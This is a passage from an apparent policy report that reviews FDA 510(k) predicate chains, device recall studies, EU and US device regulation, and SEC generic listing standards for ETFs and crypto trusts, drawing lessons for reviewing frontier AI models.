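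By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. In Australian data, repeat operations between nine months and a year after surgery were already about 2.6 times as common as with other conventional total hips.

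Most of the damage from the hip probably came from one large step at the end, when DePuy combined the three features. The hip is therefore not a very good example of drift through many tiny steps, though it is often the main example used to criticize predicate creep. A legal gap also contributed. Metal-on-metal hips belonged to class III, which Congress meant to go through premarket approval. Congress let class III devices use the easier 510(k) route only until the FDA reclassified them or wrote rules requiring full approval. In December 2012, 36 years after the law passed, 19 types of class III device could still use 510(k). The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016.

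Surgical robots also advanced by combining older devices, but with a better outcome so far. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) examines the da Vinci Si, which the FDA cleared in 2009. Because public records seldom describe a device's technology in detail, the study used the FDA's product codes, which group devices with similar uses and technology. A new code in a device's family tree suggests an important change.

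Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the robot to 50 unique devices under 15 codes. Its ancestors include laparoscopes, instruments that freeze or cut tissue, and a surgical sponge. Separate families of simple tools each became a little more complex, and then the robot combined their functions in one machine, which they call a "leap" device. They also describe "step" devices, which a company could submit mainly to create a predicate for a more ambitious product, but they don't show that any company did this on purpose.

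Their method has clear limits, since a code can change for administrative reasons and many older clearances have no public summary. They also stress that creep isn't always harmful, and point out that the da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall. Their data list 24 recalls of the Si in the middle of the FDA's three severity classes, so the record is good but not spotless. They add that a regulator that allowed only identical devices through 510(k) would stop innovation on that route.

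Approval by comparison can also leave many products dependent on a few old ones, as happened with surgical meshes, which surgeons implant to support weak tissue. Zargar and Carr examined all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, of which 74 had named predicates. The typical mesh had only one direct predicate, but its full ancestry contained 33 devices over about seven generations. Together the family trees contained 400 different devices, and 97% of them descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

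Zargar and Carr then looked for safety evidence on the eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two dated from before 1976, and six of the others had no summary in the FDA's database. The remaining three summaries mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results, and none presented clinical data. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but an outside researcher could not check the safety of the products to which most meshes on the market traced their approval.

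Twelve of the 74 meshes descended from at least one of three products that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. On average, the recalled product was three generations back. The newer meshes may not have shared the flaw, since a manufacturer may have changed the faulty part, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that such inheritance is hard to measure. IntuitionLabs reports some later evidence of it from Kadakia and colleagues (2023), who found that devices were more likely to have a serious recall if their predicates had had one.

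AI-based devices have shorter histories, but their purposes change more. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. The researchers consider this a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components.

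The pattern continued in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* identified 141 different main predicates for that year's 510(k) clearances, 50 of which did not use AI. Four-fifths of the new devices relied on a single predicate, so their ancestry is simpler than the hip's, but that doesn't make the comparison informative. If the predicate is ordinary image-viewing software, comparing an AI system with it can't show how often the AI will miss a tumour.

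None of these tracing studies measured risk at each step, so the 5% in the arithmetic is only an illustration. The studies show that long chains are normal, that many begin with untested products, and that large changes can be approved as combinations of familiar parts. Tracing a product's predecessors can't show how much harm follows on average.

The problem would be more pressing for frontier models because they could drift faster. The meshes in Zargar and Carr's study cited predicates that were about four and a half years old on average, so fifteen steps at that pace would take nearly seventy years. If the fictional Tern Labs released a new Heron every three months and compared each one with the last, fifteen steps would take less than four years. Comparing every release with one fully assessed reference model would stop the drift, but only for abilities that the reference model has. If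 Heron 9 can run a laboratory and Heron 3 could only answer questions about one, Heron 3's assessment is not a useful comparison.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The most prominent criticism of 510(k) came from a review that the FDA had requested. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, published *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*. Its committee concluded that 510(k) did not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness, and that the FDA could not fix this while the law required only substantial equivalence. The committee recommended that the agency stop modifying the process and work on a replacement that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. It did not claim that the devices already on the market were generally unsafe.

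The FDA disagreed with the main recommendation. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, said the agency did not think 510(k) should be eliminated but was open to proposals for improving it. AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade association, was much harsher. It said the conclusions did not deserve serious consideration, and objected to replacing a working system with an untested one that the committee had not described.

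AdvaMed's objection has some force because the committee left the design of the new system to later work, but the objection does not address the legal point. The FDA comes closer in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, where it maintains that the principles of safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision and that reviewers examine safety and performance data, including clinical data where appropriate.

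Both sides can be right about this, because even excellent data can show only that a new device matches an old one, which may be poor. The amount of data also varies. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an earlier study of surgical robots in which only 7.3% of 510(k) clearances included clinical data and 27.9% had no supporting data. Congress never adopted the committee's proposal, and the FDA has tried to repair the existing system.

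### Repairs that kept the predicate

The FDA's first idea, in November 2018, was to embarrass manufacturers that relied on old predicates by publishing the names of devices it had cleared on the basis of predicates more than ten years old. Citeline's *Nudging Firms To Ditch Older Predicates* describes this as a "market-based approach" to get companies to modernize. The FDA dropped the plan after public comments, accepting that an older implant may have a long record of safe use that a recent one lacks. For software, a newer predicate is often better because it is more likely to have modern protection against hacking.

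The plan would also have missed most of the problem. In Zargar and Carr's study, the average mesh had a predicate less than five years old, even though its ancestry went back decades. A rule based only on the latest predicate's age can't identify an old chain in which each device was compared with a recent one. It might even lengthen the chain by encouraging manufacturers to compare each product with the newest one available.

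The draft guidance of 2023 looks at the quality of the predicate instead of its age. It asks manufacturers to prefer a predicate that:

- went through clearance with well-established methods
- meets or exceeds the expected level of safety and performance
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use
- has no recall related to its design

These recommendations are sensible, but the FDA can't refuse a valid predicate for failing to meet them. They also concern the chosen predicate rather than its ancestors. The recalled meshes were three generations back on average, so a manufacturer could often follow all four recommendations and still have a recalled product among those ancestors.

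The guidance is not final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "under construction", together with guidance on clinical data and on evidence for implants. The agency announced no final version in its device news for late May to 25 November 2026 (*CDRH New*, 2026, and an earlier edition of the same page). In September it did announce draft guidance on applications for surgical robots, the type of device that Lefkovich and Rothenberg had studied.

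The FDA has also restricted split predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that a company may no longer use one predicate for a device's intended use and another for its technology. But the FDA still lets a company combine features from several predicates that share an intended use. Most of the leap devices in the robot's ancestry used multiple predicates this way, so the restriction would not have blocked them.

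Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest a more targeted fix. The FDA would publish a complete map of predicate relationships and use it to identify new devices that differ sharply from their nearest predicate. For those devices, it would ask for more evidence about the whole device, such as a small clinical trial. Minor updates would not need this extra evidence. The approach would have suited the ASR XL, whose features all looked familiar when considered separately.

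### Published criteria in place of a comparison

The most ambitious fix is the FDA's *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* (2019). The agency publishes performance criteria for a type of device, and a manufacturer can meet them instead of testing its product side by side with a predicate. This moves part of the 510(k) route towards what Section 1 called checked criteria.

The FDA draws on its staff's expertise, the scientific literature and data about existing devices to write the criteria. The required performance must be at least as good as that of devices legally on sale. If both the criteria and the test method come from a standard that the FDA recognizes, the manufacturer usually has to submit only a signed declaration of conformity. A manufacturer that uses its own method has to submit the underlying test data, which the FDA can request in either case.

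Fixed criteria prevent one kind of drift, because the fifteenth catheter to use the route has to pass the same test as the first, however its predecessors performed. But the criteria are based on the performance of products already on the market. If earlier clearances had let that performance decline, the new criteria could preserve the lower level, although they would stop it from falling further.

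A manufacturer must still name a predicate to show that its device has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety. The law requires this, so the FDA could replace only the final part of the comparison.

The FDA's Shuren expected the pathway to become the "pathway of choice" for many companies, according to Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future*. But RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in January 2019 that companies valued the flexibility of the existing routes and worried that a list of eligible devices might be limiting. The FDA had not yet named any eligible device types when it finalized the policy.

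The FDA's web page on the *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* now lists ten device types, including surgical sutures, conventional Foley catheters, soft daily-wear contact lenses, denture base resin and several kinds of bone plate and screw. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time when the application is on hold with the manufacturer. It has the same goal for an ordinary 510(k), so the pathway doesn't promise companies a faster decision. Figures for its use are hard to find. The industry site MedDeviceGuide estimates that abbreviated 510(k)s, the older programme that the pathway extends, make up only about 1% of clearances.

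The list is short because writing reliable criteria requires knowing how a product should perform. Engineers have known this about sutures for decades and can measure a suture's strength in a laboratory, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a new surgical robot or a new type of AI. Reliable criteria are therefore hardest for the FDA to write for products that change fast, where the risk of drift is greatest. Regulators of frontier models would face the same difficulty, and frequent releases would make it worse.

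The FDA has gone further for some simple devices and dropped the review. In June 2026 it announced that it intended to exempt certain unclassified devices from 510(k) (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the exemption covers thirteen product codes for generally low-risk, well-understood technologies, and the FDA stopped requiring submissions for them immediately, before finishing the formal rule.

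AI firms wanted similar treatment for radiology software. In October 2025 the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let eligible manufacturers skip 510(k) for four types of device that detect or diagnose disease or alert doctors to urgent scans. In exchange, the manufacturers would monitor how the devices performed in hospitals. In its petition, the company called the US process "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket*. The volume of reviews gave the request some weight, since at least 255 radiology AI devices went through 510(k) in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

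The FDA denied an exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The agency also rejected the idea that earlier clearances of similar devices made further review unnecessary. On 16 September it published another notice on exempting the same kinds of software.

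## Are individually reviewed medical devices safer?

Tracing hip implants and surgical meshes back to the earlier devices they were based on can't show whether stricter review would have prevented harm to patients. Most researchers studying this question have counted recalls, but the counts can be used to support either side. A few better-designed studies suggest that full review helps most with new and risky types of device and adds little for old, familiar ones.

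### Counting recalls

The FDA grades recalls by severity. A Class I recall is the most serious grade, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death. (Device classes run the other way, so a class I device is among the safest.)

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked up how the devices in 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Eighty (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) through premarket approval, and eight had needed no review. They concluded that the regulatory process needed reform. The American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024) summarizes a study of 157 cardiovascular devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, of which 71% had also come through 510(k).

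Those percentages don't account for the fact that nearly all devices the FDA reviews use 510(k). *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of the evidence, gives government figures for 2003 to 2007 which imply that the FDA cleared about 12,000 devices through 510(k) and approved about 170 original applications for premarket approval. It also approved about 670 supplements, which are changes to devices it had already approved. Premarket approval therefore made up about 1% of these decisions, or about 7% if supplements count, but 19% of the serious recalls. The comparison is rough because some of the recalled devices were older, but premarket approval, the stricter route, seems to have led to more serious recalls per device.

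*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared recall risk for every device that the FDA authorized by either route from 2008 to 2017. It followed the devices to the end of 2019 and adjusted for how long each had been on the market.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices authorized | 28,246 | 310 |
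| Had any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Had a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of devices with 510(k) clearance, and at 7.3 times the rate for Class I recalls. They had set out to test the hypothesis that devices with premarket approval are recalled less often.

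Earlier studies had found the opposite, including one in orthopaedics that put the risk for 510(k) devices at 11.5 times that for devices with premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues suspect that some of these studies counted each supplement as a separate device. One found nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval in nine years, with a 0.45% chance of a Class I recall, whereas Dubin and colleagues found 310 in ten years, with a chance of about 6%. Dividing recalls by almost twenty times as many products makes them look rare. A failure rate for AI models will likewise depend on whether each update counts as a new model.

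### Why the stricter route has more recalls

A count of recalls by route can't show whether premarket approval makes devices safer or more dangerous, because the two routes cover different products. The FDA uses premarket approval for products such as implantable pacemakers, which can kill when they fail, while powered wheelchairs go through 510(k). The same pacemakers might have failed more often after a lighter review.

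Recalls also depend on how hard people look for faults. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices that received premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 40.0% of those with a compulsory follow-up study had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the rest. The FDA may have ordered follow-up for the devices that worried it most, or the follow-up may have found faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so the higher recall rate doesn't show that extra monitoring is harmful.

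Recall data understate the harm done by some of the worst products. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth control implant that had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall. The DePuy hip received only a Class II recall, although Dubin and colleagues judge that it did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that received a Class I recall.

A serious recall doesn't always take a device off the market. KFF Health News reports that 164 of the 338 Class I recalls from 2019 to 2023 were corrections and 174 were removals.

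Recall counts also depend on the manufacturers, who voluntarily started between 736 and 865 recalls a year from 2020 to 2024, according to figures in Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). A careful company that reports every fault can therefore look less safe than a careless one.

### Comparing devices on the same route

Studies that compare devices within a single route mostly avoid this problem, because all the devices had to meet the same legal test. They can't show whether another route would be safer, but they can help a regulator decide which applications to examine more closely.

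The clearest warning sign is a recalled predicate, the older device that a new one is compared with for clearance. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) started with 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) process that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021, then followed 265 newer devices that the FDA had cleared by comparison with them. The newer devices were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices with other predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Some families of device may be more dangerous than others, and matching might not fully account for this.

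Banning recalled predicates would help in a minority of cases. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the next device was cleared. In the other cases, the FDA would have needed to go back and check the newer device when the fault in the older one came to light.

The FDA replied, in the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, that fewer than 150 recalls in five years is a small number compared with the more than 120,000 devices that have used the pathway. That is a fair point about the overall danger, but it doesn't explain why the danger is concentrated in certain families of devices.

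Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied a much larger group of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. The maker or the FDA had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020. Fewer than 1% of the devices cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, and their chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of devices citing no such predicates. Devices that cited more predicates also had slightly more recalls, which fits the worry about combining features from several products.

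Everhart and colleagues also found that recalls were slightly less common when a device's newest predicate was older. This somewhat supports the FDA's decision to drop its plan to publicize the use of old predicates.

Full review also misses many problems. In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, 35% of the devices had a serious recall and 10% had a Class I recall. Nearly three-quarters of the recalls had causes that dated from before approval, such as a design fault. The typical recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had usually followed patients for only six to nine months.

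The quality of the main trial was one of the few facts available at approval that predicted which devices would fail. A third of the devices whose main trial had no control group later had a Class I recall, compared with about 6% of those whose trial had a control group treated at the same time. Asking for a better trial may therefore do more good than asking for a longer application.

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement (an application to change an approved device) per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Changes may introduce faults, but companies may also make more changes to devices that already have problems.

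### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty had at least one recall. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

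A later study weakens this seemingly good evidence for requiring clinical tests. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903. The raw gap was large, with 7.8% of devices without a clinical study recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one.

Most of the gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. They estimated that a typical radiology product had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, but the margins of error were far wider than the difference. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

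Both studies had few recalls, and neither can compare the routes, because nearly all AI-enabled devices go through 510(k). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The detection problem is another possible explanation, since these companies may sell more devices and receive more complaints.

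### When the FDA relaxed the rules for whole device types

A better test is to see what happens when the rules change for some products but not others. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move.

The FDA moved twelve types of device from class III to class II, which replaced full premarket approval with comparison to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. It moved another 56 types from class II to class I, where a manufacturer generally only has to register its facility. The second change is close to approving a whole category of devices instead of reviewing each one.

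| | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not statistically clear in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Seven times as many, from a very low base | 72% more |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious adverse events | No clear change, though hospitalizations may have risen | 61–71% fewer hospitalizations |

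Removing review from the low-risk devices seems to have made them safer. Rogers argues that this happened because manufacturers had more to fear from lawsuits. While the FDA reviewed a device, its maker could often argue in court that it had followed federal rules, a defence it lost when the review ended. Safety improved most at large firms, which had assets to lose, and less at small ones, which could go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

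In 2015 the FDA dropped review for devices whose makers had already lost the legal defence, and Rogers found no change in safety. So the earlier gain probably came from the threat of lawsuits, and review seems to have done little to make these particular devices safer.

The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from class III to class II makes it less safe only during the first 30 years or so after the technology appears. For moves from class II to class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These estimates come from straight lines fitted to fairly small samples, so the exact ages are unreliable. The general pattern is more believable, because nobody knows all the ways a device can fail when the technology is new, so testing before sale can reveal more.

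The class III results need particular caution. Twelve device types are too few to rule out a moderate rise in injuries, and the study could link only three of them to data on how often doctors used them. The FDA also chose types whose review it thought it could safely relax. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if the agency moved every high-risk device to 510(k), and it doesn't cover inventions that create a new type of device.

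### The same devices under European and American rules

For many years, a private certifier could approve a high-risk device for the European market with less clinical evidence than the FDA required. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval from 2005 to 2010. Of the devices approved first in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjustment for other differences, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first group.

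This is the strongest evidence here in favour of the stricter regulator, but manufacturers chose where to launch. Companies with risky ideas had good reason to try Europe first, so the gap may partly reflect the devices rather than the review. Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues* reports that only 206 of the devices reached both markets. The EU-first group therefore includes about a hundred that never reached the United States, some of which may have been weaker products. Hwang and colleagues did not measure whether stricter rules discouraged invention.

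Researchers can study the value of testing more closely in stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a heart artery. For *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) collected monthly data on the stents used at 416 European and 372 American hospitals from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But American doctors had much better evidence. The typical stent had been tested in trials with 1,313 patients before it entered the US market. Only a fifth of the European stents had any published trial, and the typical stent in that group had been tested on 280 patients.

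Some stents on sale in Europe were in American trials at the same time. As the results came in, European doctors used those stents more often and more steadily. Neither change occurred with stents that were not in American trials. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a member of Hwang's team interprets this as a sign that European doctors sensibly wait for the American results.

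Grennan and Town then built an economic model to weigh better information against delay, cost and reduced choice. They could not statistically distinguish the US policy from the best possible one. More testing, with trials at least 16 months longer, would have raised Europe's total benefit by 3–7%. Europe also benefited from the information produced by US testing. If the US had cut its testing to the European level, Europe's benefit would have fallen by 6.4%.

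The study measures which stents doctors chose, on the assumption that their choices reflect how well the stents worked. It can't show what happens without any safety testing, because both regions required some. It also leaves out the effect on early-stage invention, which may be the biggest drawback of strict review. And stents are an unusually favourable case for trials, since heart specialists are a small group who follow the results closely.

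### How far this applies to AI models

In their stent study, Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned practically nothing about stents from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If someone had done this as well as a clinical trial does, at no extra cost, the gain would have been 15–18%. Likewise, a chatbot with a hundred million users could keep causing a problem that nobody identifies unless somebody collects incident reports and links them to particular models.

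The finding about recalled predicates probably applies to frontier AI too. A regulator that used the fictional Heron 3 as a reference model would need a list of every later approval that relied on it, so the regulator could reopen those approvals if Heron 3 turned out to be unsafe.

Rogers's results support lighter treatment for products whose failures are well understood. An AI model that transcribes speech might soon qualify, but a model with a new ability to carry out cyberattacks would not, no matter how many earlier models its developer had released. The 30-year and 63-year figures can't be used to predict how long AI models will take to qualify, because researchers may learn how a type of model fails much faster than that, or the models may change before researchers understand them.

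Liability is a weaker substitute for review when the possible damage is very large. Rogers found that small firms responded less to the threat of lawsuits because they could not pay the worst claims. Even the richest AI developer could not pay the claims from a disaster that killed millions of people.

Most importantly, a defective hip implant injures the people who receive it, one at a time, so a registry can reveal the pattern while the number of victims is still limited. Some AI harms, such as bad medical advice, are similar, and incident rates could help a regulator control them. But a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could kill people who had never used it. Its safety record might be perfect until then, so a low rate of past incidents would be poor grounds for skipping the review.

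There are also too few frontier models for this kind of research. Even the gap Hwang and colleagues found, 27% against 14%, takes about 150 products in each group to detect reliably. Model withdrawals would also be as hard to interpret as device recalls. In a simple count, the shutdown of Fable 5 after so much testing would look like evidence against testing.

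## What happened when financial regulators replaced individual approval with published criteria?

The FDA's criteria-based pathway covers only ten types of device. US financial regulators have used published criteria much more widely, replacing individual approval for futures contracts in 2000, most exchange-traded funds in 2019, and many commodity and crypto trusts in 2025. The changes made it much quicker to launch new products, and the number of funds and futures contracts grew greatly.

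Safety is harder to judge, because a financial product can do harm in several ways. Investors can lose money through a risk they didn't understand, traders can manipulate the product's price, and the product can break down in a crisis and spread losses to firms that never bought it. The published criteria mostly deal with manipulation and with whether the product works mechanically. They do much less to limit investors' losses, because US securities law relies mainly on disclosure and allows funds that are very poor investments.

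### Exchange-traded funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange all day. Large trading firms can give the fund a basket of securities in exchange for new shares, or return shares in exchange for securities. If the shares cost more than the fund's holdings are worth, these firms can profit by creating more shares and selling them, which brings the price back down.

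The Investment Company Act of 1940 forbids parts of this arrangement unless the fund has an exemption. From 1992, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, granted exemptions by individual order. The SEC's *Exchange-Traded Funds* (2019), which introduced the new rule, estimates that a typical application cost about $100,000 in legal fees and other direct expenses. The median wait for orders issued between 2007 and early 2019 was 213 days. One applicant in ten waited 87 days or less, and one in ten waited more than 669.

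These figures overstate the burden per fund. From 2000, an order usually let the sponsor launch later funds on the same conditions without applying again, so about 300 orders supported nearly 2,000 funds. The old system therefore worked partly like a developer licence, with a long wait for new sponsors and a much shorter one for established sponsors. It also gave competitors different terms, because from about 2006 the SEC put tighter limits on the baskets that new applicants could exchange for shares, while sponsors with older orders kept more freedom.

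Rule 6c-11 replaced most of the orders with a single set of conditions. Among other things, a fund must:

- list its shares on a national stock exchange
- publish its full holdings on its website each business day
- publish figures showing how closely its share price follows the value of its holdings
- adopt written policies for choosing baskets, and keep records

The SEC cancelled the old orders for funds that the rule covered, which put those funds on equal terms. It also requires funds to report each year whether they rely on the rule, so it knows which funds are using its class approval. Some environmental regulators lack this information about their general permits.

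The SEC approved the first ETF in 1992, first proposed a rule for ETFs in 2008, and adopted one in 2019. By then, funds were already doing most of what the rule's main condition required. When SEC staff checked 150 randomly chosen ETFs, all of them already published their complete holdings every day.

A new fund still has to register with the SEC, but registration generally takes effect automatically after 75 days, according to K&L Gates' *The SEC Seeks Novel Ideas for Novel ETFs* (2026). The number of ETFs grew from nearly 1,900 in 2019 to more than 4,600 by the end of 2025, according to SEC figures cited in *SEC Requests Public Comment on Novel Exchange-Traded Funds* (Fuller, Gluck and colleagues, 2026). That is an increase of about 450 a year even after closures, compared with an average of 137 new funds a year from 2007 until the rule. The rule doesn't explain all of this growth, because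 launches had been speeding up for decades, from an average of 10 a year between 1993 and 2002 to 62 a year between 2003 and 2006.

### What the ETF rule left open

Rule 6c-11 controls how a fund works but, as Fuller and colleagues point out, does not restrict what the fund invests in. This mattered little when most ETFs tracked a broad stock index. Sponsors have since used the same structure for funds that multiply the daily return on a single company's shares, use complex options, or follow crypto assets.

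McGee and Gillison of Reuters quote Dan Sotiroff, an ETF analyst at the research firm Morningstar, as saying that "riskier and riskier products" came to dominate new launches from 2020. About 98% of the filings Morningstar tracks now fall into at least one category the SEC considers novel. Conventional index funds still hold most of the money, so the figure reflects what sponsors are developing more than what the typical investor owns.

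The SEC originally excluded the most unusual structures from Rule 6c-11. Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's return, still needed individual orders, as did ETFs that were one share class of a larger mutual fund. The SEC has since loosened both exclusions. A separate rule in 2020 opened Rule 6c-11 to leveraged funds whose risk is no more than roughly twice the benchmark's. In April 2026, the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) allowed one exchange, NYSE Texas, to list share-class ETFs without individual filings.

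The SEC still reviews each fund's registration, but K&L Gates reports that the agency is concerned about whether its staff have enough time to resolve legal questions before a registration takes effect. Staff have received largely identical filings in rapid succession, and AI may be helping sponsors copy one another's filings much faster. The SEC has also asked whether some sponsors bring out new products sooner by repurposing funds they registered but never launched.

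The problem became acute with ETFs based on event contracts, which pay out if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election. In *Statement On Novel Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) thanked sponsors for delaying a number of novel funds while the agency considered their implications. This was much like the White House asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The SEC had published a process with a deadline, disliked the funds that were about to pass through it, and relied on the companies to wait.

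On 30 June 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should change the process. Its questions include whether Rule 6c-11 should restrict certain assets, whether novel funds should face a longer review, and whether the SEC should be able to delay a registration on its own initiative. K&L Gates complains that the request never precisely defines "novel". This is a serious problem for any system that fast-tracks ordinary products and reviews novel ones individually, because someone has to decide which products are novel before the review starts.

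The consultation may not lead to stricter rules. Law360's *ETF Issuers Urge SEC To Focus On Risk Over Novelty* reports that exchanges and fund companies want the existing ETF rules to cover novel funds, while consumer groups firmly oppose funds based on sports or election bets. In The Block's *SEC opens ETF rule review following crypto fund surge, prediction markets push* (2026), TD Cowen analysts predict that the SEC could allow more kinds of funds as soon as 2027.

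### Commodity and crypto trusts

A trust that simply holds gold or bitcoin isn't legally an ETF, because it doesn't invest mainly in securities, so Rule 6c-11 doesn't apply to it. Before September 2025, a stock exchange that wanted to list such a trust usually had to propose a change to its own rules for that one product. The SEC then took public comments and had up to 240 days to decide.

Under this procedure, the SEC did not let any trust holding bitcoin list until January 2024, more than ten years after the first sponsor filed its registration in July 2013. Carlton Fields' *No More Waiting in the Wings* explains that the agency rejected earlier proposals because of the risk of market manipulation. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had acted arbitrarily, since it had approved comparable products based on bitcoin futures. A backlog formed after the first listings, with at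 least 60 crypto proposals waiting in March 2025, according to The Block's *SEC delays ETF filings for Dogecoin, XRP and others* (2025).

On 17 September 2025 the SEC approved "generic listing standards" for these trusts at three exchanges. An exchange can now list any trust that meets the standards without asking the SEC to approve the listing. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2025) requires each commodity or crypto asset that the trust holds, or tracks through derivatives, to pass at least one of three tests.

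| Test | What the exchange must establish | When the asset must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored market | The asset trades on a market in the Intermarket Surveillance Group, whose members share information about suspicious trading | At listing and afterwards |
| Regulated futures | Futures on the asset have traded for at least six months on a federally regulated exchange that shares trading information | At listing and afterwards |
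| Existing ETF | A listed ETF is designed to have at least 40% of its net asset value exposed to the asset | At listing only |

The trust must also publish its holdings daily. It can't use leverage or bet on a fall in prices. If less than 85% of its assets are readily available to pay investors who want to leave, it needs a written plan for that risk. The plan matters for crypto trusts that earn extra income by staking, because staking can lock up their coins for a time.

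All three tests are mainly meant to give the exchange information that could reveal manipulation. The SEC says its decision does not depend on whether a product is a good investment, so a coin with no practical use could qualify if its futures traded on the right kind of exchange.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that crypto products were still too new for generic standards and that the SEC should review each one. The SEC replied that it had dealt with crypto products since 2013 and had approved 28 proposals since 2022. But every crypto approval cited in its order involved bitcoin, ether or both, so the agency was using its experience with the two largest and most heavily traded coins to justify a rule that also covered other coins.

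The commissioners also disagreed about the standards. Investment Executive reports that Atkins praised them for widening investors' choice and speeding up listings. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw accused the agency of "passing the buck" on its reviews and said the public would get new and arguably unproven products as a result.

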